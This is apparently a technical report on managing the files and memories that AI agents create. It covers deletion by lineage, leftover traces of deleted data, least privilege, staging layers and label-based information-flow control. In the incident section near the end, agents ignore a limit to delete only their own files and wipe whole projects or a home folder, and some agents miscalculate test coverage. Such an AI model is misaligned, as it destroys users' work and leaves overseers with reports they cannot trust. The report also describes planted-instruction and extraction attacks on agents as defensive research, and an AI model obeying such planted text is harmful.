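Keeping everything is risky because old transcripts can contain passwords and customers' details, the GDPR may require their deletion, and a court can demand whatever still exists. *AI compliance* (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's podcast, describes organisations that can't tell which uses of Microsoft's Copilot create records, so they keep the data longer to be safe. Qflow regards keeping too much as mainly a matter of cost, which underrates these risks, but it also warns that if a record is missing, nobody may be able to reconstruct a decision years later.

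A better approach is for the harness to assign the class when an artifact is created, since it already has much of the information it needs, such as the session, the user, the folder and often the source of the data. It could label everything in a scratch folder as intermediary and set a deletion date, then treat a file as a record once the agent posts it to a shared folder. Qflow similarly recommends that software capture a record when a person adds AI material to a decision memo, moves it into an official system or shares it. Qflow sells such software, but its argument doesn't depend on the product.

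For years, US agencies using NARA's Capstone approach have decided how long to keep e-mail mainly by the role of the account's owner, so a senior official's mail is generally permanent and a clerk's is temporary. This inevitably keeps some trivial messages and loses some important ones, which agencies accept because the alternative is judging millions of messages one by one. The approach now extends beyond e-mail, and NARA's *Draft General Records Schedule for Agency Review* (2026) invited comments on revised rules for "Email and Other Electronic Records" managed this way. ISO's standard also leaves room for automation by letting software that routinely performs records processes count as one of the parties responsible for them.

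A class assigned at creation can turn out to be wrong, because an artifact's status depends partly on later use. Software can detect when somebody shares the late-payers export, but not when a manager withdraws a customer's credit because of a figure on the screen. The company would still need a person to mark the evidence for that decision, and a deletion date late enough for them to do it. Marking that evidence is far less work than classifying every file, since most files never influence a decision.

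The harness should also assign the class by fixed rules. If the model chose the class, an attacker could plant a note that persuades it to label a stolen extract as permanent, or the only evidence of an attack as temporary. Fixed rules are not a very good way to judge content, but an administrator can read them and predict the results.

Labels would also make legal holds easier to limit. In January 2025, OpenAI told the court that it had no existing way to preserve only the conversations that mentioned the publishers' work, a statement the News Plaintiffs say was false. The order that followed covered nearly all users. If a company labels its artifacts by source and task, it can offer to preserve, for example, everything made from the billing database in March and let the rest expire on schedule.

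## Why deleting the original is not enough

A company can delete a file on schedule and still have most of its content, because an agent may have already written that content into other artifacts. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives an example in which a user, Alice, sends her agent her new door code, 74200. By the end of the day, the agent has summarised her messages and saved the code as a separate fact. A week later, it uses the summary to write a profile of her, and a backup program copies everything overnight. If Alice then asks the agent to forget her message and the software deletes only that message, the code is still in the saved fact and the backup, and probably in the summary and the profile.

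### The lineage graph and the closure of a source

A lineage graph records which inputs the agent used to make each artifact. Each artifact is a point, and an arrow leads from every input to whatever the agent wrote from it. In Alice's case, arrows lead from the message to the fact and the summary, and from the summary to the profile. The message is a source because it came from outside.

The closure of a source is the source and everything made from it, directly or through other artifacts. For a set Φ of things to forget, Ameur and colleagues define it as

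Cl(Φ) = Φ ∪ {o : Anc(o) ∩ Φ ≠ ∅}

where Anc(o) contains all the ancestors of an artifact o. The closure of Alice's message has four members: the message, the fact, the summary and the profile. Each of them may also have copies in backups.

The size of the closure depends on what counts as an input. Ameur and colleagues' "sound rule" counts everything that was in the prompt when the agent wrote the artifact. If the summary was in the prompt, the profile belongs to the closure even if it mentions only Alice's hobbies, because nobody can be sure that the model ignored the summary. A looser rule counts only the inputs that most resemble the new text. It produces smaller closures but can miss an input that contributed only a single detail.

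*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to remove information from AI systems, extends deletion to anything that could restore the information, such as an old snapshot. It uses the term "split forgetting" for cases where information is deleted in one place but remains available in another. In the survey's example, someone deletes a record of an old address, but a cached reply still contains the address.

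### Content, behavioural and derivational residue

The survey distinguishes three forms of residue, which is any remaining trace of deleted information, in a requested report as well as in a log. Content residue is text that someone can still read, like the saved fact with the door code. Behavioural residue influences what the agent does. If the agent had arranged for couriers to leave parcels inside Alice's building because it knew the code, that arrangement would be behavioural residue, even if it didn't include the digits. Derivational residue lets someone work out the information, for example from a note that the new code is the old one plus 100.

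Deleting the raw text removes only content residue, and only where that text was stored. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) found that deleting the stored record had no effect in its tests, because the information survived in the agent's answer, summary, plan and cache. In one set of tests, 98% of the leaks went through arguments that routed the agent's tool calls. These leaks affected what the agent did, but a search of its replies would have missed them.

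### What the delete buttons leave behind

ChatGPT users can delete saved memories and chats, but Ding and colleagues note that deletion works separately for memory, chat history, files and connected apps. Ohrimenko (2026) gives two examples in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*. When she asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, the fact reappeared in the next exchange. When she removed a fact from Copilot's saved memories, the assistant said it would not retain the fact but later referred to it. The fact was still in the chat history.

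Gemini lets users delete individual prompts, but the assistant's later replies remain and can reveal what the prompt contained. After a user deletes "I live in Paris", a recommendation for a place in Paris still suggests where they live. These are single examples, so they can't show how often such deletions fail. The companies acknowledged Ohrimenko's reports.

Ameur and colleagues tested whether deleted text stays on disk in mem0, an open-source memory program. They sent version 2.2.1 six messages, two of which contained a total of three secrets, and mem0 wrote 11 memories. They then searched for memories about the secrets and deleted three memories with mem0's own delete function. None of the remaining memories mentioned a secret, so a user would have thought the deletion had worked, but all three secrets were still in mem0's files.

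When mem0 deletes a memory, it writes the old text into a history it keeps for that memory. Deleted secrets also remained in the database file behind mem0's search function. In a longer run with 60 messages, mem0 deleted 20 memories, but six secrets remained in the history. An edit history makes it possible to restore a memory that an attacker has changed, but only because it keeps the old text. A program that offers both restoration and permanent deletion therefore needs two commands, and the user has to know which one the delete button runs.

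### Raw text and summaries

*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) measured how much a deletion achieves at different depths. Researchers planted an invented access token in each of 50 chat histories, and the agent stored the raw text and a summary of key facts. After deleting the token in several ways, the researchers tried to extract it with direct questions, indirect questions and prompts that pretended to switch on a developer mode. The table gives the leakage scores published in June 2026 for agents that summarised key facts. A score of 0.20 means the attacks recovered 20% of the tokens word for word from the most exposed part of the memory.

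| What the software did | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted the raw text only | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Deleted the raw text and rewrote the summaries | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Deleted the token from raw text and summaries | 0 | 0 |
| Replaced the token with a redaction mark everywhere | 0 | 0 |

The score of 0.20 looks low for a failed deletion because most tokens had never entered a summary. Before any deletion, attacks on Gemma recovered 83% of the tokens with raw text alone, compared with 20% when the agent stored summaries of key facts. For the tokens that did reach a summary, deleting the raw text made no measurable difference. Summarising therefore protects many secrets by leaving them out, but it creates a second copy of the others.

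Rewriting the summaries only halved the leakage because the software did not fully remove the old summaries first. The order matters because a model can't put a token into a new summary if the token is nowhere in its input. The two methods that reached zero leakage also had an easy task, since each token had one exact spelling. Searching for exact text would not find a medical diagnosis that the agent had paraphrased.

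### Secrets that survive in pieces

Because an agent could answer correctly after a deletion by guessing, *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of agents, all running Qwen2.5-7B. One agent in each pair received an invented secret and wrote a summary, and then the original message was deleted. The other went through the same steps with a harmless message instead.

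A single direct question recovered the deleted secret in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of a second set of 200 cases with unfamiliar names and wording. Agents that had never received the secret did not reveal it in any of the cases. Across all the questioning strategies, 3,081 of 3,088 successful recoveries came with the attacker's first question.

The summaries in this test just joined the stored messages together, so it isn't surprising that they contained the secret. In another experiment, the researchers removed every complete copy of each secret, a three-part code, so a search for the full code would have found nothing. The agent's memory still held the parts in separate records, along with the rule for joining them. Three models reconstructed the exact code in 62% to 99% of cases. When the researchers left out one part, no model recovered the whole code, but the models still disclosed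 the other two parts in most cases.

Deleting by lineage removed every summary whose recorded sources included the deleted message and rebuilt it from the remaining messages. After that, no question recovered the secret in any of these tests. Saleh and colleagues call this an idealised upper bound because their benchmark recorded every source, which a real memory system may not do.

Another test used a filter to stop the agent from saving a deleted secret again. The filter blocked every attempt, but new sessions could still produce the secret from the old summary. Such a filter is useful after a complete deletion, when a user or a restored file might reintroduce the information.

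A company that tests its own deletions should read the agent's full replies as well as the test score. In one setup, two models had a measured recovery rate of zero because they put their answers in a different field from the one the scoring program checked. The secret appeared in 77 of 104 replies from one model and 78 of 104 from the other.

### How Linera makes a closure unreadable

Deleting a closure normally requires finding all its members, including those in backups. Ameur and colleagues' system, Linera, avoids the search by encrypting every memory and making its key depend on the keys of the inputs. Alice's door code would go through these steps:

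1. Linera gives Alice's message a random tag t and computes the message's key, F(S, t), from this tag and a master secret S.
2. When the agent writes the summary, Linera records everything in the prompt as its parents. This includes new messages, earlier messages shown for context and any memories the agent retrieved.
3. Linera computes the summary's key as k = H(k₁, …, kₘ, F(S, t′)), where k₁ to kₘ are the parents' keys and t′ is the summary's own tag. H is a one-way function, so nobody can work backwards from its result to the inputs.
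4. When Alice asks the agent to forget the message, Linera "punctures" the master secret. The new version of S still works for every other tag but can't produce the value for the message's tag.
5. Nobody can now compute the message's key, and therefore nobody can compute the keys of the fact and the summary. The profile becomes unreadable too, because its key depends on the summary's.

To see how puncturing works, suppose that tags have three binary digits, which gives eight tags from 000 to 111. The master secret is a number at the top of a tree. A one-way function turns it into two numbers, one for tags starting with 0 and one for tags starting with 1, and each of these splits again until every tag has its own number. To puncture tag 011, Linera deletes the number at the top and keeps those for the branches 1, 00 and 010. These still generate the numbers for the other seven tags (4 + 2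 + 1), but not for 011. Linera's real tags have 32 digits, so each puncture adds at most 32 numbers to the secret.

The encrypted profile in last night's backup needs the same key, so destroying the key makes that copy unreadable without anyone touching the backup. This works only if no old copy of the master secret survives. An administrator must keep the secret out of ordinary backups, for example by storing it in a hardware module built to protect keys.

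Linera also encrypts the embeddings used for search, because someone can recover much of a text from its embedding. It stores them in small groups, and each group's key depends on the keys of all its members.

To test the system, Ameur and colleagues inserted door codes and similar secrets into long conversations and had language models write memories of the conversations. They then deleted the messages with the secrets and gave an attacker every file and all current keys. They counted a secret as leaked if the attacker could read it or identify it from an embedding, or if a readable memory made from the deleted message still mentioned its topic. The table shows the results for their largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, on ten conversations with 71 secrets. The model wrote memories either after each session or after every four messages.

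| Deletion method | Leaked, whole sessions | Leaked, four messages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 | 70 |
| A separate key for each item | 67 | 69 |
| Linera, counting only the three most similar inputs as parents | 13 | 0 |
| Linera, counting everything in the prompt | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary deletion often leaves the old text in unused parts of a database file. Encrypting each text with its own key solves that problem, but a summary has a separate key and stays readable after the original is deleted, so 67 secrets still leaked. The looser version of Linera leaked the topics of 13 secrets because the model had used the message in a summary that was not similar enough to it for the software to link the two.

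### The cost of a long prompt

Linera's strict rule also erases memories that have nothing to do with the secret. A memory becomes unreadable as soon as a user forgets any of the messages behind it. If f messages are behind a memory and users forget a random share p of all messages, the probability that the memory survives is about

(1 − p)^f

Suppose users delete 1% of their messages. A memory derived from four messages survives with probability 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.961, so Linera erases about 3.9% of such memories. If each memory is derived from 135 messages, the survival probability is 0.99¹³⁵ ≈ 0.257, and Linera erases about 74%.

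An agent can easily reach such numbers without very long prompts. The session-level agent in the tests retrieved three earlier memories before it wrote a new one, and each retrieved memory depended on earlier messages. The next table shows the results for the 7B model. The answer score, out of 100, measures how closely the words in the agent's answers match the correct answers, for questions that could still be answered from the remaining messages.

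| | Whole sessions | Four messages |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of messages behind a memory | 181.5 | 3.8 |
| Memories lost after forgetting 1% of messages | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| Memories lost after forgetting 10% | 99.6% | 32.7% |
| Answer score before forgetting | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| Answer score after forgetting 1% | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| The same, after rewriting lost memories | 27.9 | 31.8 |

For the average of 181.5 messages per memory, the formula predicts a loss of about 84%, more than the measured 73%. Using the average overstates the loss because memories with few messages behind them survive much more often. When Ameur and colleagues applied the formula to each memory's actual number of messages, it predicted a loss of 77%.

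The agent can repair this loss by rewriting the lost memories from the messages that remain. The session-level agent rewrote 169 sessions in 19 minutes, which restored its answer score. But a company that deletes raw conversations early and keeps only summaries could not repair them, because the agent would have no messages to work from.

Writing from four messages at a time kept the losses small and gave better answers in these tests. However, the model copied more secrets word for word, 68 instead of 60, so short prompts cannot replace tracking lineage. The settings of existing software can make the losses much larger. Mem0, for example, includes the last ten messages in its model's prompt whenever it extracts memories. With Linera added, only 1 of 11 memories survived in the short test and 3 of 130 in the longer one.

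The late-payers table of average delays is an extreme case because it depends on all 40,000 billing rows, so erasing a single customer puts the whole table in the closure. The table is easy to rebuild if somebody has kept the agent's script, which can recalculate the averages from the remaining rows.

### Deleting by provenance without encryption

Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, defines an input as broadly as Linera's strict rule does, but deletes messages instead of making them unreadable. DeLLM sits between the user and the model and keeps a lineage graph, which she calls a provenance graph. For each question, it searches the stored conversation and adds up to five relevant messages to the prompt. It then records arrows from the question and each of these messages to the model's reply. When the user asks it to forget something, DeLLM finds the matching messages, follows the arrows and deletes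 everything it reaches.

This design depends on its short prompts. Chatbots usually include the latest exchange in every prompt, so each reply depends on the one before it, and deleting one message would require deleting the rest of the conversation. Limiting the prompt to recent messages doesn't avoid this. In one of Ohrimenko's examples, the model sees only the last five messages, but its fourth message repeats where the user lives. The eighth message then reveals the location too, although the original statement is no longer in the prompt.

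Ohrimenko tested DeLLM with 100 invented people, each of whom told the assistant ten facts and later asked it to forget one. An ordinary assistant that kept the whole conversation and was instructed to remove facts on request still answered questions about the forgotten fact correctly 96% of the time with one model and 98.5% with another. DeLLM did so only 2.5% of the time with both models, close to the rate for an assistant with no memory, and still answered every question about the other facts correctly. In a separate test on 100 fairly short, pre-written conversations, DeLLM's short prompts made it less accurate. It answered 79% of the questions correctly with one model and 69% with the other, compared with 84% and 76% for an assistant that saw the whole conversation. In a test with longer messages and a longer history, DeLLM was more accurate than that assistant, scoring 89% to 68% with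 one model and 84% to 82% with the other.

A simpler method deletes every message close in meaning to the request. In a test with 20 of the invented people, a moderately strict setting left 9% of the facts meant to be forgotten available and reduced accuracy on the other facts from 100% to 86%. A setting strict enough to match DeLLM's deletion rate reduced that accuracy to about 26%. No setting was both thorough and precise, because a message can reveal a fact without resembling it.

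DeLLM's definition of deletion is weaker than Linera's in one respect. It requires only that the model can no longer receive the message, so an operator could mark the text as deleted and leave it on the disk. That would be enough for a user who doesn't want the assistant to mention an old job again, but it wouldn't protect Alice's door code from someone who steals the computer.

A third possibility is to replay the agent's work without the forgotten input. *Forgetting Without Restarting* used lineage to replay only the affected steps. This removed the leaks as completely as a full reset, but recomputed only 133 tokens instead of 1,235. A cruder clean-up also removed the secret, but it deleted artifacts that would have existed even if the agent had never seen the secret.

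Tests of deletion therefore need to check what the agent still remembers, as well as whether it has forgotten what it was asked to delete. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) includes questions about facts that nobody asked to delete, such as a user's usual work schedule. It also checks whether the agent can still learn similar information later. An agent that has forgotten a user's old degree plans should be able to remember new ones.

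### Facts that other messages give away

Tracing a source's lineage finds whatever an agent made from it, but not a separate message that contains the same fact. If Alice gives her door code in two messages and asks the agent to forget one, tracing that message's lineage won't find the other. Ameur and colleagues' proof assumes that sources are independent of one another, but a person's messages often aren't.

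*MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder version of this problem, in which no remaining message states the secret. It placed 456 secrets in 15 conversations that each covered one to three months, and several ordinary messages together revealed each secret. For example, a contract names a company, a filing names its owner, and a dinner booking names the owner's spouse. None of these messages was derived from the one that stated the secret, so they would all remain even if that message and everything derived from it were completely deleted.

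The researchers tested whether secrets could be recovered after they deleted the message that stated each secret and everything derived from it. When they gave the model all the surviving evidence directly, it could still work out 85% to 99% of the secrets. When they instead asked the assistant, which used the same model but relied on its normal memory search, deletion seemed much more effective because the search often failed to find the relevant messages.

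They then let a language model choose ten more messages to delete, out of 20 that the memory search had suggested. In one typical setup, the assistant answered only 10.3% of the questions correctly, but 44.3% of the secrets could still be recovered from the evidence. Testing the deletion by asking the assistant would therefore have missed about three quarters of the remaining risk.

Removing three well-chosen messages was enough for the average secret and five for the hardest, so ten deletions should have been plenty. The main problem was that the search didn't suggest the right messages. For example, a dinner booking shares no words with a request to forget a business relationship. Considering more candidates helped more than deleting all 20 original ones.

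No memory system can fully solve this without deciding how much else the user is willing to lose. Alice probably wants to keep a restaurant booking even if it could help someone reconstruct a confidential deal. Ohrimenko suggests that the software show the user which messages it plans to delete and why, then ask for confirmation. This seems sensible for a handful of messages, but few people would check a list of several hundred.

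### What remains out of reach

The evidence for these deletion methods comes from fairly small models and artificial secrets. Ameur and colleagues used open models with at most 7 billion parameters, and the secrets were mostly codes and invented names in a few standard sentences. Larger models may copy such details more or less often, which would change how much ordinary deletion leaks but not whether Linera's encryption works. Secrets in natural language, such as a family conflict the agent has described in its own words, are harder to count, and Saleh and colleagues leave them for future research.

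Linera also depends on a complete view of the prompt. If an agent uses a shell command to copy a memory into an ordinary file, the memory software doesn't record the link, and the file stays readable. Any text that left the system before the deletion request, such as a report that a colleague has downloaded, also stays readable. Xu and colleagues point out that an outside service's confirmation does not prove that it has deleted anything.

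A model's temporary calculations can carry traces of a deleted exchange. In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) modified Google's Gemma 3 to record which stored keys and values came from each exchange. When a user asks the assistant to forget an exchange, such as one about buying a fourth bicycle, the software can exclude the values computed from it. The model then reveals fewer deleted answers than when it is merely told to forget. But the model had already read the exchange when it computed the values for later messages, so an attack could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never contained the exchange. Rebuilding the memory from the remaining conversation removes this influence but requires processing that conversation again.

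For deletions that cross several systems, Xu and colleagues propose reporting what share of all possible routes to the information has been tested and what share has passed. Suppose Alice's door code could be in ten places, and the operator tests eight and finds it in one. If all places have equal weight, the report would give 80% tested and 70% passed. The two untested places, perhaps a provider's backup and a file on a flatmate's phone, still count in the total, so the operator can't improve the result by leaving them out.

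## Least privilege applied to artifacts

An artifact is hard to delete once copies and summaries of it exist, so it is easier to limit where it can go from the moment an agent creates it. Computer scientists worked out the main ideas for this in the 1970s, when many people shared one large computer and needed to keep some of their data separate.

### Principles from the 1970s

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles, including least privilege, which means giving programs and users only the access they need. This limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens any later investigation, because fewer programs could have misused a particular privilege.

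Another principle is fail-safe defaults, which means a program has no access unless a rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to grant access, a user can't work and complains, but if the administrator forgets to refuse it, everything seems to work and the mistake may go unnoticed. For example, colleagues who can open the late-payers export have no reason to report it.

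In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how someone can let a borrowed program work on confidential data without letting it pass the data to anyone else. He listed several ways the program could leak the data. It could store the data until the program's owner next called it, write the data to a permanent file, or write it to a temporary file that the owner could read before the file disappeared. It could also signal the data by slowing the computer down in a pattern that another program could detect.

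Lampson concluded that a confined program must be memoryless, keeping nothing from one call to the next, and that any program it calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it. An agent that saves memories breaks the first rule by design. The late-payers agent also breaks the second, because its nightly job runs without the harness and its limits.

### Why limiting the running agent is not enough

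Even if the late-payers agent can read only the billing columns it needs, with a credential that expires after an hour, these limits don't apply to the CSV file it creates.

More people may be able to open the file than could query the database, because the database's access rules don't apply to the file and anyone with access to its folder can open it. The file also outlasts the credential. If the finance employee moves to another department next month, an administrator can withdraw her database access, but she will still have 40,000 rows from it on her laptop.

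*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) describes the general problem that most access controls check whether a program may open an object now, but not where the information can go afterwards. Software can limit where information goes when an agent creates a file, when the file moves into shared use, when someone combines its contents with other data, and when the agent deletes something.

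### Private creation

Under fail-safe defaults, only a new file's creator can open it at first. On Linux and macOS, each file has separate permissions for its owner, a group of users and all other users. These are usually written as three digits, one for each, where 4 means read, 2 means write and 6 means both. A program normally requests 666 for a new file, which would let everybody read and change it. The operating system then removes the permissions listed in a setting called the umask.

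| Umask | Resulting permissions | Who can read the CSV export |
|---|---|---|
| 022 | 644 | Every account on the computer |
| 027 | 640 | The owner and one group |
| 077 | 600 | The owner |

The common umask of 022 makes little difference on a laptop with one user, but the nightly job runs on a company server where many employees may have accounts. If the harness sets the umask to 077 before it starts the agent, new exports are private unless the agent changes their permissions.

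The umask applies only when a program creates a file. If last night's export has permissions 644 and the job overwrites it, the file keeps those permissions. Creating a file with open permissions and restricting it a moment later is also risky, because another program may open it in between. Files in a cloud folder usually inherit the folder's sharing settings, so a file that must be private from the start should be created in a private folder.

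Giving the agent its own account would also keep out other programs that run under the employee's account. The employee would then need explicit access to anything the agent made, which is an advantage here because she could receive the report without the export.

### Staging and promotion

An agent preparing a report for the finance department works in a private staging area that the user can throw away. The report has to move into a shared folder before the department can use it. This step, called promotion, is a good time for a check because someone can inspect the actual file.

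Programmers can keep an agent's edits separate by using a git worktree, an additional working folder with its own copy of a repository's files. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) describes how the delivery company DoorDash uses worktrees to remove outdated feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a program on or off. An engineer first confirms which setting the code should keep. An agent then edits the code in its own worktree, runs the tests and submits the change as a pull request for engineers to review. If the attempt fails, removing the worktree discards the edits in it.

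Engineers accepted 31 of 50 such removals without changes and 14 after minor revisions, but had to correct the other five significantly. The agents were told to make sure that tests covered at least 95% of the changed lines, but they sometimes miscalculated this figure. The company's separate automated checks caught the error in six cases. A check before promotion is therefore more reliable if the agent doesn't perform it.

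A worktree isolates only the files in it. DoorDash also had to stop its build tool from leaving a background process running, because that process could carry data between worktrees. If the late-payers agent had made database changes or sent messages, a worktree would not have contained them.

Simha Sethumadhavan, a computer scientist at Columbia University, explains the underlying difficulty on the blog Computer Architecture Today. A processor often predicts which instructions a program will need next and starts on them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the work and the program continues unaffected. It can do this because its instruction set defines exactly which results count as committed.

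An agent also acts on a guess about what the user wants. It may write files, start programs and send requests before anyone notices that the guess was wrong. No comparable definition specifies which of these effects were tentative or which must be undone.

Sethumadhavan expects developers to get better at removing visible leftovers, such as folders full of junk, because users complain about them. Hidden traces are harder to remove. The Spectre attack of 2018 showed that even a processor's discarded work leaves traces that an attacker can measure. An agent's hidden traces include summaries of its context sent to other companies' servers. The user can't inspect them there, and each company can argue that another should clean them up.

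Within one computer, software can provide the missing boundary. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, built YoloFS, a file system that holds all of an agent's changes in a separate layer. The agent sees its changes as if they had been applied to the original files, but those files stay the same until the user commits the changes. The agent can return to an earlier state, but it can't commit anything itself.

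The researchers tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code did not prevent the damage in any of them, although in one it asked the user before going ahead. With YoloFS, it saw a list of changed files after each command and undid the damage in eight tasks. In the other three it considered the changes normal, including a deployment script's deletion of the source folder. Those changes were still waiting for approval, so a user who noticed the problem could have rejected them.

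*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar staging layer in a shell for agents, but applies changes automatically if they satisfy a security policy. Otherwise, the user accepts or rejects all the changes from a command together, because accepting only some could leave a settings file that refers to a file that doesn't exist.

Staging doesn't work for a message, because nobody can take it back once another computer has received it. Flowsh therefore checks network requests before it sends them. It treats even a request to read a web page as a possible leak, because the address can contain confidential data.

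### Labels that follow data

A check at promotion can't control what people or programs do with the report later. Saltzer and Schroeder used the phrase "putting strings on information" for limits that still apply after somebody has received it. They knew of few computer systems that did this. One was ADEPT, which recorded the classification of everything a program read and gave the program's output the highest of those classifications.

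Denning put this idea into a general mathematical form. Every piece of data has a security class, and a rule determines the class of anything made from two pieces. The result must be at least as restricted as each input, because otherwise a program could remove a restriction by mixing in harmless data.

A label can also list the people who may read the data. Suppose Ana and Ben may read the billing rows, while Ben and Carla may read the sales team's notes on the same customers. An agent uses both to write a report. The people who may read the report are those who appear in both lists:

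{Ana, Ben} ∩ {Ben, Carla} = {Ben}

Ana could learn about the sales notes from the report, and Carla could learn about the billing data, so only Ben may read it.

Ana's manager may want her to see the report too. *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) allows for this by recording who owns each source. The report's label would record that finance permits Ana and Ben and that sales permits Ben and Carla. Finance has already approved Ana, so she needs only the sales team's permission. A label listing only Ben would not show whom to ask. Loosening a label this way is called declassification, and each owner can do it only for its own part.

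Labels can also record trust. If an agent combines trusted and untrusted data, the result is labeled untrusted. A memory note based on a stranger's comment would keep the untrusted label even if it looked like an official rule.

### What agents with labels can do

FIDES, an experimental system from Microsoft, applies least privilege to the model's own context. According to *SPA* (2026), FIDES combines the labels of everything the model has read and checks every later tool call against the combined label. If the agent has read an e-mail from a stranger, for example, a policy can prevent it from sending confidential data.

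One untrusted e-mail makes the whole context untrusted. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), FIDES and another system, CaMeL, reduce this problem by dividing the work between two models. The main model plans the task without reading the e-mail. In FIDES, the software stores the text under a variable name, and a second model, which has no tools, can read it and return an answer in a fixed format, such as a date. The main model can then use the date without seeing the rest of the message.

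*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of tasks with planted instructions. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack. It also completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o and the policies were on, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. Hiding untrusted text therefore made strict policies easier to work with, but with the policies off, the extra machinery reduced task completion by a modest 6.3%.

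Blocking attacks on AgentDojo is limited evidence that a system's policies work. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compared CaMeL with its own system, ELBA, on the benchmark's Slack tasks. Both resisted all 105 attacks even with their policies switched off, so the test can't show how much protection the policies added.

Flowsh records which files a command opens and which servers it contacts, and stores their combined labels with each file the command writes. A later session that opens the file inherits its restrictions. Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh on the assumption that an attacker controlled everything the model wrote after it read a planted instruction, so Flowsh could not rely on the model to ignore the instruction.

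The evaluation compared Flowsh with three sandboxes and a simpler system that labels only the agent's context. GPT-6.2 Sol attempted 17 office tasks three times with each. There were two settings, one with an approver who could permit blocked actions and one without.

| Set-up | Tasks completed with approver | Approval requests per completed task | Tasks completed without approver | Successful attacks without approver |
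|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 100% |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 7.7% |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0% |
| Context labels only | 60.8% | 1.8 | 35.3% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0% |

With an approver, Flowsh's task completion rate was about eight percentage points lower than the lax sandbox's, and it asked for approval far less often. Without an approver, the rate was about 35 points lower. Nearly all of that drop came from tasks with untrusted data. Flowsh completed 12 of the 33 runs with untrusted data and all 18 runs that used only trusted data. The hardest tasks combined untrusted and confidential data, as the late-payers agent would if it read comments on its report while handling billing rows.

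The approver in these tests was a program that never made a mistake, so the results with an approver show what is possible with perfect decisions. Flowsh took 17% to 34% longer than the lax sandbox. It ends every process when a command finishes, which prevents the leftover processes described earlier. But this rule caused 21 of its 86 failures on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, because those tasks needed a server or something similar to keep running.

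In the tested configuration, an agent that had read only trusted data could send confidential data anywhere. This policy is meant to stop strangers from stealing data, and it would not have stopped the late-payers agent from posting the billing export by mistake. Kim and colleagues note that an administrator can remove this exception, but doing so leads to more approval requests.

The labels also work only where Flowsh checks them. If the employee attaches the CSV file to an e-mail from her usual mail program, nothing stops her, because Flowsh treats all activity outside the agent as trusted.

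### Labels that become too strict

Labels become stricter as data mixes. Suppose the agent adds a third source to the report that only Ana and Carla may read. Nobody appears in all three lists, so nobody may read the result. This especially affects files that agents update repeatedly. When a command changes a file, Flowsh combines the file's old label with the new one, so a memory file can collect restrictions for months even after somebody deletes the sensitive lines.

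Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured this effect, known as label creep, in simulated teams of agents, without using a language model. Certain tool calls introduced sensitive data, and an agent that received any of it kept the sensitive label from then on. The researchers measured the share of all tool calls that either introduced sensitive data or were made under that label. This share roughly measures lost usefulness, since a policy might block those calls.

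Restrictions spread less when agents could send data directly to the agents that needed it. In a 20-call task with four sensitive calls, passing everything through a central coordinator raised the share of restricted calls by about five percentage points over the best arrangement. Dividing the work among more agents also helped, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Giving the sensitive calls to only a few agents reduced the spread as well. No arrangement prevented it completely, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need a way to loosen labels.

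Somebody then has to judge what is safe to release. In an example from Myers and Liskov, researchers may publish a medical study if it covers enough patients that nobody can extract information about any one of them. Finance could apply the same test to the table of average payment delays and release it to sales after removing customers with a single invoice.

Software might take over some of these decisions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that a verified signature on technical documentation could justify trusting it more than an ordinary web page. It also recommends using labels in addition to least-privilege access control, not as a substitute for it. This seems right for the late-payers agent. A label can restrict the 40,000 exported rows, but there would be far less to protect if the agent could read only the 900 relevant ones.

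### Deletion limited to the agent's own files

Staging areas and private folders fill up, but asking an agent to clean up after itself can lead it to delete files that should be kept. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. In one, a user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all of the project's code. In another, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

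A third agent tried to delete a file named `~`. In the shell, `~` stands for the user's home folder, and the agent had not marked it as an ordinary character, so it deleted the home folder instead.

In the study, 39% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks involved deletion. Where the outcome was known, 40% caused a loss that nobody could fully reverse. People are more likely to report a disaster than a successful clean-up, so these figures don't show how often agents make such mistakes.

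The first user had stated the right limit, but the agent ignored it. Blocking the usual delete command would not have been enough either, because an agent can delete a file in many other ways, such as with a line of Python. The limit has to apply to the files themselves, whichever command the agent uses.

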